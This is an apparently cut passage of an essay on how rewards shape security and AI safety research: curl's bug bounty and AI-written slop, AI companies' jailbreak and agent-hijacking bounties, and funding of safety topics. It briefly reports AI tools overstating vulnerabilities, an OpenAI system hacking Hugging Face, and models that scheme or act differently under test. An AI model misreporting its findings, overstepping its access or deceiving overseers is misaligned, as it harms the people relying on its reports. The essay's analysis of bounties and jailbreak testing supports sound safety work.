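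The bad reports did little harm in those years because the worst were the quickest to dismiss, usually within minutes. Stenberg warned, however, that long, well-written reports of flaws that didn't exist could take far longer to disprove, and chatbots turned out to be very good at writing them.

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week. About a fifth were what maintainers call AI slop, machine-written text that sounds expert but describes no real problem. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, reports final totals of 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in rewards. The share of reports confirmed as real flaws fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Larger rewards can't explain the fall, because the average payment per confirmed flaw was about $1,150 in both the earlier count and the final one.

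AI also helped people find real flaws while the bounty was still running. In October 2025 the maintainers finished working through 809 possible problems from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 17 October that about 15% led to fixes. As of his 13 December newsletter, all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had come from AI tools. In his 20 December newsletter, he counted 12 new reports on HackerOne, none of them confirmed, but good reports also arrived that week, some by email.

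The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on 31 January 2026. In its public notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the project said that bounties give people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. Joshua Rogers, a well-known bug hunter who uses AI himself, supported the decision, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* (2026).

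### After the rewards ended

When curl stopped paying, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 12 February 2026 that fewer reports were coming in, but he couldn't tell why. The new inbox had already received some slop and a report of a real flaw that had been in the code for over 20 years.

GitHub lacked features the maintainers needed, so they returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wondered whether the people who sent slop had gone for good or just hadn't found the new address.

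By April the slop had almost disappeared, but there were more reports than ever. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the volume was about double the 2025 level and that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and most were very good. According to the newsletter of 18 May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours on one Thursday that month. Two years earlier, it had taken two months to receive that many.

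| Period | Reward | Where people reported | Reports | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | About 6 a month | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer than before | Not published |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

By November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They had confirmed 87 in almost seven years of paying rewards. Most of the recent flaws were minor, but one that curl fixed in October was among its worst in years. An Anthropic employee found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities.

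The better reports gave the maintainers more work, because a real flaw needs a patch, a search for when it first appeared and a public advisory, while a bogus report needs only a rebuttal. At the 2026 rates, 200 reports would contain about 30 vulnerabilities and 86 ordinary bugs, and the other 84 would be neither. Stenberg wrote that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours, and the project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In October, he explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* that curl had begun handling minor flaws in public so that outsiders could share the work.

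Stenberg complained in his newsletter of 11 April 2026 that very few of the people who report flaws in curl ever contribute a fix. Curl had stopped paying for reports more than two months earlier, so a bounty that pays only for finding flaws doesn't easily explain the lack of fixes.

### Why the case doesn't settle what the money did

Within about two months, curl stopped paying, changed its reporting platform twice and began to receive reports from people with much better AI tools. The share of reports that were confirmed had been about 15% for more than five years while curl was paying, which suggests that the reward alone did not cause the bad reports. After the payments stopped, that share rose, but the number of reports also doubled. Ending the reward was probably not the only reason for the improvement, because the number of reports should have fallen as people hoping for easy money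 left.

Better tools probably explain most of the recovery. When Stenberg asked other maintainers on Mastodon, people from more than 20 projects said they too were getting more reports of higher quality. One was Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, has long paid bounties, so reports can apparently improve even if a project keeps paying. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had seen the same change were probably more likely to reply.

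The low volume in February is harder to explain. Hunters may have lost interest without the money, or they may not have noticed the new address. The price of AI may also have contributed. After several days without a report in April, Stenberg wondered in his newsletter of 24 April 2026 whether there was some truth in the jokes blaming AI companies' higher prices.

A reward may do harm mainly when reports also take little effort to write. Before chatbots, a hopeless report took more effort than the likely reward was worth, and without a reward there is less reason to send one. This fits curl's record well, but so does the simpler explanation that people's AI tools invented flaws in 2025 and found real ones in 2026.

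Some similar open-source projects that paid rewards had seen no surge in reports like curl's by the time curl stopped paying. So rewards and chatbots don't always produce a surge, and curl may have been an unusually tempting target because it is so widely used. Other programmes have had trouble since. The software project Node.js has dropped its bounty, Jackson reports in *Bug bounty isn't dead, but the old model is breaking*, a blog post from the security company Aikido. The Internet Bug Bounty has paused its payouts, and Ars Technica's *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* describes companies suspending bounty programmes because of AI-generated reports.

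A project much like curl that had kept paying through the spring of 2026 would make a useful comparison. If its confirmed rate had also tripled, the reward would look fairly harmless, but if slop had kept arriving alongside the good reports, Stenberg's decision would look wise.

The case does show that people will report many real flaws without a bounty, at least when searching for them takes little effort. Some of those people work for companies that sell AI tools and benefit from showing what the tools can do. Others want recognition. One reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the public register of software flaws, after curl declined to list a bug as a vulnerability. MITRE rejected the appeal after more than four months. The report dated from when curl still paid bounties, so the hope of money may also have been a motive.

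### How hunters respond to the size of a reward

In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng estimated from HackerOne's data that raising rewards by 10% brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports (a price elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2).

On that estimate, doubling the rewards would bring in roughly 7% to 15% more reports. Suppose a company pays $1,000 each for 100 valid reports a year. At $2,000 each, it would get 107 to 115 reports and pay $214,000 to $230,000, up from $100,000. Each additional report would cost roughly $9,000 to $16,000, because most of the extra money would go to hunters who would have reported anyway. The journal Critical Care Medicine had the same problem when it paid its referees.

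The estimate covers only valid reports. A higher reward may increase the number of bad reports much more than the number of valid ones, particularly now that bad reports are so easy to write. The estimate also counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally, though a company might gladly pay $16,000 for a report of a disastrous one.

Omer Akgul and colleagues surveyed and interviewed bug hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023). In the largest of their three studies, 159 hunters rated rewards and the chance to learn as the most important benefits, and reputation as among the least important. Scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw that a programme covers, mattered most when they chose between programmes. They rated slow replies and disputes with the companies as the worst problems.

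These answers don't necessarily conflict with the low elasticity. A hunter may insist on some payment but care more about whether the target suits her skills and whether anyone will reply. Survey respondents may also understate their wish for recognition, as Bénabou and Tirole's model would predict. Both studies predate the tools that have changed the reports curl receives, and hunters who can now search a large program overnight may respond differently to payment.

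### What AI companies pay for

AI companies have long paid for reports of ordinary security flaws, such as a way to break into a user's account. Some also pay for reports of safety flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks, which get a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many questions.

OpenAI announced a public bug bounty programme in March in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026). It mostly covers agents, AI systems that take actions for a user. For example, an attacker might plant text that makes someone's agent leak private information. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around its account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can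 take a specific step to fix them.

OpenAI deals with dangerous biological information separately. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one universal jailbreak that got answers to all five test questions. In July, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the scheme a continuing private programme. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the original terms, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

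Doubling the reward lowers the chance of success an expert needs to break even from 32% to 16%, if she expects to spend 80 hours on the problem and values her time at $100 an hour. That may interest a few more specialists. But if they respond only as much as the hunters in Sridhar and Ng's data, the number of successful reports will rise by no more than about 15%.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that produces detailed, harmful biological information. The amount depends on how accurate and detailed the answers are. Participants apply through HackerOne and get free access to the model for testing. They may say publicly that they take part, but they can't describe any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed the weakness. The top reward was $15,000 in 2024, when Anthropic invited people to test safeguards it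 had not yet released.

Google offers up to $20,000 for an AI flaw, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on an effective altruism forum. It pays most for flaws in its most important products, especially flaws that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak private data, and it also pays for ways to steal a model. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content and false statements that a model makes up.

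### How many people take part and what they earn

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours each, trying to break an early version of one of the company's safeguards. At $100 an hour, the same amount of professional testing would have cost over $300,000.

A later public challenge drew 339 participants and produced more than 300,000 chat messages and replies. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That averages $162 per participant, though nearly all of them earned nothing. Many presumably took part for fun or to test their skills, and a company can get a lot of cheap work from such people for as long as they enjoy it. But an income that depends on winning is a poor basis for a career in AI safety.

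OpenAI's public programme has paid out much less. The June post counts six rewarded reports since July 2025, some months before OpenAI publicly announced the programme. The average reward over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The critic who wrote the post thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Other possible explanations are that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanations are right without knowing how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected some of them.

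curl publishes both its valid and its invalid reports once it has dealt with them, so anyone can work out its confirmed rate and judge whether it treated a hunter fairly. AI companies have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they could publish the number of reports, the confirmed rate and the total paid without helping an attacker.

### What the rules encourage people to look for

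Suppose a tester has a free week and two ideas. One is a long shot at a universal biological jailbreak, with a 2% chance of earning $50,000. The other is a hunch that a model hides its mistakes from users, which she has a 50% chance of confirming. The first is worth $1,000 on average. The second has no set reward, and even if OpenAI agreed to pay its $250 minimum, it would be worth only $125 on average. She may think the hidden mistakes matter more, but the jailbreak's expected reward is at least eight times as large.

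This is sensible if the companies have correctly judged which dangers are worst. Help with biological weapons could contribute to enormous harm, and a company can test for it with a fixed set of questions. Bounty rules are much harder to write for deception, or for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. If bounties became a large part of how outsiders test AI systems, dangers that are hard to define would get less attention. Bounties are a small part now, and salaried researchers can work on the dangers that bounties don't cover.

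Limits on what a bounty covers only guide people who read the rules. curl's bounty covered its software and not its website, yet a surprising number of the bad reports were about the website. Many were about it exposing information the project had published on purpose.

Secrecy also takes away most of the recognition a hunter would get for her discovery. She can't publish it, so she can't use it to impress an employer or explain it to a colleague at another AI company, whose models may have the same weakness. That gives her more reason to care about the money, and the companies may have to offer more than an open programme would to attract the same people. A safety researcher who wants to publish may prefer a weaker model she can study without signing an agreement.

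### The June 2026 critique and possible replies

The June post argues that the AI companies' programmes are too narrow. Its author wants every company to pay for evidence that a model substantially helps with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, takes harmful actions as an agent, or schemes against its users. An attacker who wants help with a weapon may need to succeed only once, so requiring a flaw to work half the time would exclude serious dangers.

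The danger is real, but OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% rule only to attacks that hijack an agent. The post itself quotes OpenAI's terms as allowing less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

Reliable attacks are also easier to check, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If an attack works half the time, a checker who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 2% of the time, the checker needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance. A company could automate those attempts, or accept a rare but serious failure if the hunter supplies complete records of her tests. That would be fairer than a fixed reliability threshold, though checking would cost more.

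OpenAI's public programme doesn't pay for reports of forbidden content because, OpenAI says, the problem is complex and ordinary security fixes don't solve it. This is a reasonable argument against paying for every rude or mildly inappropriate answer, since people could produce endless variations. It is less convincing for information that would help someone build a weapon, and OpenAI evidently agrees, because its private programme pays for reports of that.

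The critic would also like the private programmes to admit more people without a record in the field, perhaps after a trial in a test environment. curl's history supports this. Most of its reports come from people its maintainers have never heard of, and they could hardly have known in 2019 that Sintonen would find so many flaws. But an application process protects reviewers from slop, and a trial would keep most of that protection while giving unknown testers a chance.

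Advertising the bounties inside the chatbots, as the post also suggests, would be riskier. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 100,000 sends a report each month, the company gets 5,000 monthly reports. Checking them at three hours each would occupy about 90 people full-time. An AI company can afford this more easily than a group of volunteers can, but those people might find more serious flaws by testing the model themselves.

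Higher rewards for the worst flaws are easier to defend. The critic suggests reserving them for flaws such as a model guiding a novice through the whole process of making a weapon. The company would pay only if someone proved that such a flaw existed, and the cost would be tiny compared with the harm the flaw could cause. A very large prize could still attract thousands of hopeless entries, so it would need an application process or a deposit.

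*AI Safety Bounties*, an earlier report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests offering hunters better access as well as money, such as letting them examine a model's internal activity or train it further. This might particularly appeal to people who want to learn, a benefit rated highly by the hunters in Akgul and colleagues' study. It would also help testers find flaws that don't show up in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's free access to its model is a more limited version of this.

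The June post proposes that language models grade the reports, which would reduce the work of checking them just as AI has reduced the work of writing them. A model could probably grade jailbreaks fairly well against a fixed list of questions, but it may be less reliable on less predictable flaws. For example, when Anthropic's Mythos model analysed curl in May 2026, it listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, and the maintainers agreed with only one.

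In November, Stenberg and his team received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. They confirmed five, or 11%, after raising their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so the scanner usually found real defects but often overstated their severity. One of the remaining four reports suggested a patch that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

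## Whether money changes which problems are studied

Bounty rules steer testers towards flaws that a company can define in advance. Salaries and grants leave researchers more choice, but can also steer them towards problems whose results funders and employers find much easier to judge.

### Dividing time between two problems

Suppose a researcher works on two problems. One is to improve a filter that blocks jailbreaks, and her funder can measure her progress by testing the filter against a fixed set of attacks. The other is to find out whether a model is hiding its aims, and it may be years before anyone knows whether she has made progress. She finds both interesting and gives each 20 hours a week. If the funder offers her a bonus for improving the filter, she might start spending 40 hours a week on it and only ten on the other problem. The funder would see better results and a researcher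 who works longer hours, and might never notice that she had halved her time on the other problem.

Economists call this the multitasking problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better, because teachers paid by test scores would drill pupils in whatever the tests covered and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when a fixed wage is in fact better.

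Let B_1 be what another hour on the measurable problem is worth to the funder, and B_2 what another hour on the unmeasurable one is worth. Each further hour of work is more of a burden to the researcher. C_11 and C_22 describe how fast that burden grows with the time she already spends on the same problem, and C_12 how fast it grows with the time she spends on the other. The best bonus for an hour's worth of measured progress is then

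(B_1 − B_2·C_12/C_22) / (1 + rσ²(C_11 − C_12²/C_22)).

The ratio C_12/C_22 is the time she takes from the unmeasurable problem for each hour she adds to the measurable one. In the example it is 0.5, because she added 20 hours and gave up 10. In the denominator, r is her dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. The larger either one is, the smaller the bonus should be. If the measurement is exact, the denominator equals 1.

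Suppose an hour on either problem is worth $100 to the funder. The best bonus is then 100 − 0.5 × 100, or $50. If an hour on the unmeasurable problem is worth $200 instead, the best bonus is zero. With a bonus, the funder would gain 20 hours worth $100 each and lose ten worth $200 each, so the researcher would work ten extra hours a week without adding any value for the funder. At $300 the formula gives −$50, so the funder would do better to penalise her for progress on the filter, even though the filter is useful.

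Holmstrom and Milgrom get their starkest result by assuming that an hour on a measured task tires a worker exactly as much as an hour on an unmeasured one. Any bonus for the measured task then leads her to spend all her time on it. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed salary is best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The fixed salary works only because they also assume that people do some work willingly. A researcher on a fixed salary has no financial reason to prefer either problem, and she is content to divide her time as her employer asks.

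The second remedy they suggest is to put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. A safety group could pay a contractor for each test rerun and give a fixed salary to whoever thinks about what the tests miss. But the person who runs a test a hundred times is often the one who notices that it measures the wrong thing, and splitting the jobs could lose that insight.

Most AI safety researchers already have fixed salaries or grants, but promotions and grant renewals work like delayed bonuses. These incentives can weaken the protection that fixed pay should give to work that is hard to measure. If a funder decides after two years whether to renew a grant, based mainly on publications, a sensible grantee will choose a problem that yields publications in that time.

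### How a topic can gain researchers

A topic can grow without any researcher losing interest in another topic. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. A funder announces that it wants more interpretability work, and five years later the field still has 100 researchers, but 50 of them do it. Thirty people may have switched topics to get the money. Or nobody may have switched, and the funder may have supported 30 newcomers who already liked interpretability while 30 people working on other topics ran out of money and left. Or an AI company may have hired 30 people from the rest of the field and assigned them to interpretability.

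The funder would see the same growth in each case, but the effects on the field would differ. People who switch have to learn a new subject, and may return to their old one when the money ends. If the funder selected people who already liked the topic, nobody's interests have changed, but the field has lost the knowledge of those who weren't selected. A company can reassign its staff within weeks. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The company disbanded the team ten months later, after its two leaders left.

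### What it costs to move a scientist

The best evidence on whether money leads scientists to switch topics comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most scientists propose their own projects, but sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists whose proposals for this money were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

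So grants did change what scientists studied, at least for a while. Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million before changing the content of her research by 30%, which is more than the NIH pays under any of its common types of grant. He based the estimate on who had chosen to compete, how much money was available and how far each scientist's earlier work was from the topic.

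Scientists mostly applied for targeted grants when the topic was already close to their own. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1% affected a scientist's decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The size of the fund mattered far less. Much of the apparent steering is therefore likely to be selection, with money going to scientists who already worked on similar topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the published version of the study, Myers adds that targeted grants may still be worth their cost because they attract more productive scientists.

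A Swedish study of targeted grants found that applicants moved further toward the funder's topic than comparable scientists who didn't apply. Preparing an application may have caused this shift, or scientists who were about to change direction anyway may have been more likely to apply.

The $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and security in 2025 would have paid for about 88 such changes of direction at $4 million each. The price in AI safety is surely much lower. A medical scientist who changes topic may have to replace equipment and retrain a laboratory, whereas an alignment researcher mainly needs computing and time to read. Many people in AI safety are also new to it and have less to give up by switching. Myers knew of no grant that simply helped scientists change their focus, though AI safety fellowships come close.

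Switching may also make the research less influential. Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the further scientists moved from their past work, the less impact their new work tended to have. This is only a rough warning for AI safety, because a researcher who moves to a neglected problem will have few colleagues to cite her, however useful her work is.

Prizes may draw researchers to a topic for less money than grants do. In 2021, Jin, Ma and Uzzi found that scientific topics grew unusually fast after work on them won a prize. The prize may have attracted people by making the topic respectable, or the judges may have been good at picking topics that were about to grow quickly anyway. If respectability caused the growth, a modest, well-known award for research on hidden aims could attract more people than the same money spent on one grant.

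### What companies study and what they pay others to study

AI companies employ many safety researchers and favor different topics than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies' most influential safety papers were about alignment and about testing models, mostly before release. Research on bias came largely from the universities.

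Papers on high-risk uses and effects of AI in the real world, such as medical advice, persuasion and misinformation, made up only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Since the universities neglected these areas almost as much, company money can't be the only reason.

The counts for individual topics are more suggestive. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted 53 university papers on misinformation and eight from companies. On factual and coding errors, they counted 28 from universities and 24 from companies, although the companies published less than half as many papers overall. A company can sell a model that makes fewer errors, and it has less to gain from showing that its model helps to spread falsehoods. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought that puts the risk of human extinction first, but they test neither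 explanation. Their counts come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, and they leave out any work the companies didn't publish. The difference in topics could be because managers choose the projects, because companies and universities attract different people, or because companies keep some results private.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were more common than average in research on how people share misinformation, and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This pattern would suit a company that wanted attention on its users' choices instead of its product.

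Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the companies redirected researchers or picked ones whose interests already suited them. Their data on authors point towards picking. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Access to data may also affect which problems researchers study, because they can run their own experiments on how users respond to false headlines but may need a platform's permission to study its algorithm.

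The evidence on AI research in general is weaker still. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, company-funded papers cited work from a slightly narrower range of fields. Ten fields accounted for 77% of the works they cited, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers with none.

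A gap of two to five percentage points is small, and the fields a paper cites are only a rough guide to its topic. Gnewuch and Ruas also seem to have chosen the ten fields that company-funded papers cite most, which would produce some gap by itself. Companies may simply fund computer vision and language research because they use it. The data don't show that any researcher changed topic after taking company money, and they end in 2022, before the boom in commercial chatbots.

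AI safety researchers say that cost affects what they do. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, about research with human participants, such as experiments on whether chatbots manipulate people. Researchers of every kind valued such studies more than they carried them out. They rated obstacles from 0 to 4, and lack of funding (2.3) ranked second to lack of time (2.6).

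One interviewee designed a study of how people interact with AI, but dropped it after losing a major grant because it would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, so the same money would have paid for over 300 of them. A funder that measured value in papers per dollar would never choose the study with people. These are the researchers' own accounts, and those who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in human studies than most. But the abandoned study is a clear case in which funding determined what a researcher studied.

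The survey also shows that money isn't the only pressure. One doctoral student described having to disguise an interest in AI's social effects as ordinary AI research because a supervisor cared only about better scores. A larger stipend wouldn't remove that pressure, but a grant that belonged to the student might.

### How the mix of AI safety research has changed

AI safety began with philosophy and mathematics and now consists mostly of experiments on real models. A July 2026 history of the field lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including papers, grants and the founding of organisations. Foundational and strategic work made up 67% of events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 on, when technical safety work made up about 60%.

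Foundational work made up six of the nine events (67%) in the table's first period and about five of the 82 events other than grants (6%) in the last, so its share fell much more than its number. It seems to have continued at a similar or even faster pace while the rest of the field grew.

If grants had driven the change, money should have arrived before papers or alongside them. According to the history, the two were poorly matched. Grants explicitly for interpretability totaled only about $1 million, yet papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. That is about 37 times as much research as would be expected from its grants. Almost all of the $97 million in grants for evaluations came in 2024 and 2025, after specialist groups had been testing models for two years. In governance, money came before papers.

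The table's compiler gives several warnings. The number of events depends on how much was recorded, and the search was much more thorough for 2024 and 2025 than for the early years. Paper counts come from keyword searches, which pick up unrelated work and count some papers under several topics. Part of the growth in these counts comes from widening the search terms over time. The explanations of why a topic rose or fell are the compiler's own interpretation. The data for 2026 cover only half a year.

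The $1 million figure for interpretability needs even more caution because it leaves out salaries at AI companies, and Anthropic has published much of the best-known interpretability research. It also leaves out a $50 million investment in one interpretability start-up and about $84 million in grants that the compiler couldn't assign to a single topic. With these included, interpretability might not look short of money.

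Funders have preferences. In early 2025 more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, which gives through Coefficient Giving. It had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and some long-standing groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had done much of the early mathematical work on idealised agents, and in 2024 it turned from technical research to communications and policy. Some researchers in that tradition could fairly say that the money went to other kinds of work.

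The rival explanation is that capable language models made experiments possible. In 2013 nobody could test whether an AI system would deceive its users, because no system was capable of it, so theory was the obvious choice. Once models could hold a conversation and write code, a student with a small budget could spend a week running an experiment that earlier researchers could only imagine. Researchers would then have moved to empirical work whatever funders preferred.

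The timing supports the explanation based on models more than the one based on funding. Interpretability grew quickly with few grants, and papers on training models with human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, largely because companies needed the technique for their products. According to the history, mathematical work on agents also received more grant money than its number of papers would predict, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that funders gave it too little. But the two explanations overlap. Funders may have come to prefer experiments because experiments had started to work, and their money then helped more people run them.

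A sudden loss of funding would be a better test. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before the exchange collapsed that November. Its grantees lost their funder for reasons unrelated to their research topics. If many of them switched to topics that Coefficient Giving supported, while similar researchers with other funders kept theirs, that would be good evidence that money changes which problems AI safety researchers study.

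### The money expected from AI company staff

A much larger change in funding may be coming. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's $380 billion valuation at the time, the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. They would be worth about $200 billion if the founders still held the same stakes and Anthropic reached the $2 trillion valuation mentioned in reports of its planned stock market listing. That sum is over 100 times what Manifund expects philanthropists to give to AI safety in 2026. Other employees have also pledged shares.

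Nobody can enforce the founders' pledges, the shares could fall, and much of the money may go to causes such as malaria prevention. But even 2% of $37.8 billion would be about $760 million.

Critics worry that these donors will favour research that suits AI companies. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects money to go to groups that run evaluations, do alignment research or design rules that companies can accept. It expects much less to go to MIRI or to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. She is a disappointed applicant, and a funder could also turn down a group because it thought the group's strategy was wrong.

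The same goes for Anthropic's staff. Many of them joined because they believe that a careful company at the front of the field makes AI safer, and someone who believes that will sincerely think alignment research is a better use of money than a campaign to stop AI development. Their donations could therefore shift the field toward alignment research even if none of them considered their shares. Either motive would affect a researcher with a different view in much the same way.

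New money for some approaches could weaken the others even if it doesn't reduce their funding. If campaigners for a pause have $10 million and technical research grows from $500 million to $5 billion, the campaigners still have $10 million. They would lose out only if their staff left for better-paid technical jobs, or if politicians took the size of each camp as a measure of who was right, but both seem quite likely.

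Supporters also point out that individual donors can pay for things a foundation can't. American law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from funding political campaigns and restricts their support for lobbying. By March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who are prominent advocates of AI safety laws. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has sharply criticised effective altruism, says he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their money to improve the industry they know best.

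Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Thousands of donors with different opinions could do that. But most have demanding jobs and little time to read proposals, so many may hand their money to an adviser, and Coefficient Giving is the largest one. The same few people would then decide where far more money goes.

Those people are already stretched. In late 2025, three staff members at Coefficient Giving were responsible for more than $140 million a year in technical safety grants, and one grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety proposals. A grantmaker with a long queue also has a multitasking problem. She can approve a new benchmark from a known group in an afternoon, while an odd theoretical proposal from a stranger might take her two weeks. Even if she thinks the odd proposals are just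 as promising, she will fund fewer of them. Hiring more grantmakers might broaden the field more than any change in donors' opinions.

Recipients can also refuse money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes none from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. A group that turns down such donations keeps more freedom to choose its topics, but it may have to compete for staff with groups that accept them.

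### Paying for work that companies would have done

Outside money could also change research topics less than it seems to, because AI companies have their own reasons to pay for safety. A model that harms users damages the company's brand and exposes the company to lawsuits and regulation. According to one recent argument, a company will spend on safety until another dollar spent there brings no more profit than a dollar spent on making its models more capable.

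Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million a year on safety research. A philanthropist then pays an outside group $10 million for research on stopping chatbots from giving harmful answers, which the company would otherwise have done itself. The company can use the results, cut its own safety budget to $90 million and spend the other $10 million on making its models more capable. The total amount of safety research stays the same. If the company would have done only 70% of the work the philanthropist funded, the $10 million has added $3 million worth of research.

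The argument applies equally to careers, since someone who trains a company's models to behave well may be doing a job the company would have filled anyway. Its proponent thinks such jobs can still be useful, because people who care about catastrophic risks may do the work better than a replacement would, and may object when a company hides a problem instead of fixing it.

The calculation assumes that outside research can fully replace the company's own, which is rarely true. Outsiders usually publish, so other companies and regulators can use their results, while a company may keep its findings private. Getting a result a year earlier can also matter because the field moves so fast. Outside work can even raise a company's spending. For example, if a university group shows that models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, every developer has a new problem to pay for. OpenAI's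 £5.6 million for the British Alignment Project suggests that companies want some research they don't plan to do themselves, although it may also have been good publicity.

The risk that a grant pays for work a company would have done anyway probably depends on the topic. Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrated on alignment and testing, so the risk is high for grants to improve the behaviour of today's chatbots. They found no company papers on addiction to chatbots or on relationships with them, so the risk must be much lower for those topics. A funder who wants to add something new might start with them, provided the problem is important as well as neglected.

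A bolder version of the argument holds that visible failures push companies and governments to act, so research that prevents small failures also removes the pressure to prepare for large ones. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and AI companies then had stronger reasons to spend on safety. The argument's proponent would rather fund political advocacy and ambitious research that won't affect today's products, and suggests that companies shouldn't yet adopt some methods for containing untrustworthy AI systems.

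That is a dangerous bet because it depends on failures big enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from, followed by a sensible response. It also assumes that containment methods will be ready when they are needed, although nobody would have tried them in practice.

No study has measured how much philanthropic money goes to work that companies would otherwise have funded. Funders could start measuring this by keeping a list of good proposals they turned down for lack of money. If AI companies published similar results for 30 of 100 such proposals within two years, then roughly 30% of the money needed to fund the list would have gone to work that was going to be done anyway. Sorting the list by topic would show where a grant adds the most.

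## How the terms of a grant or prize affect the quality of research

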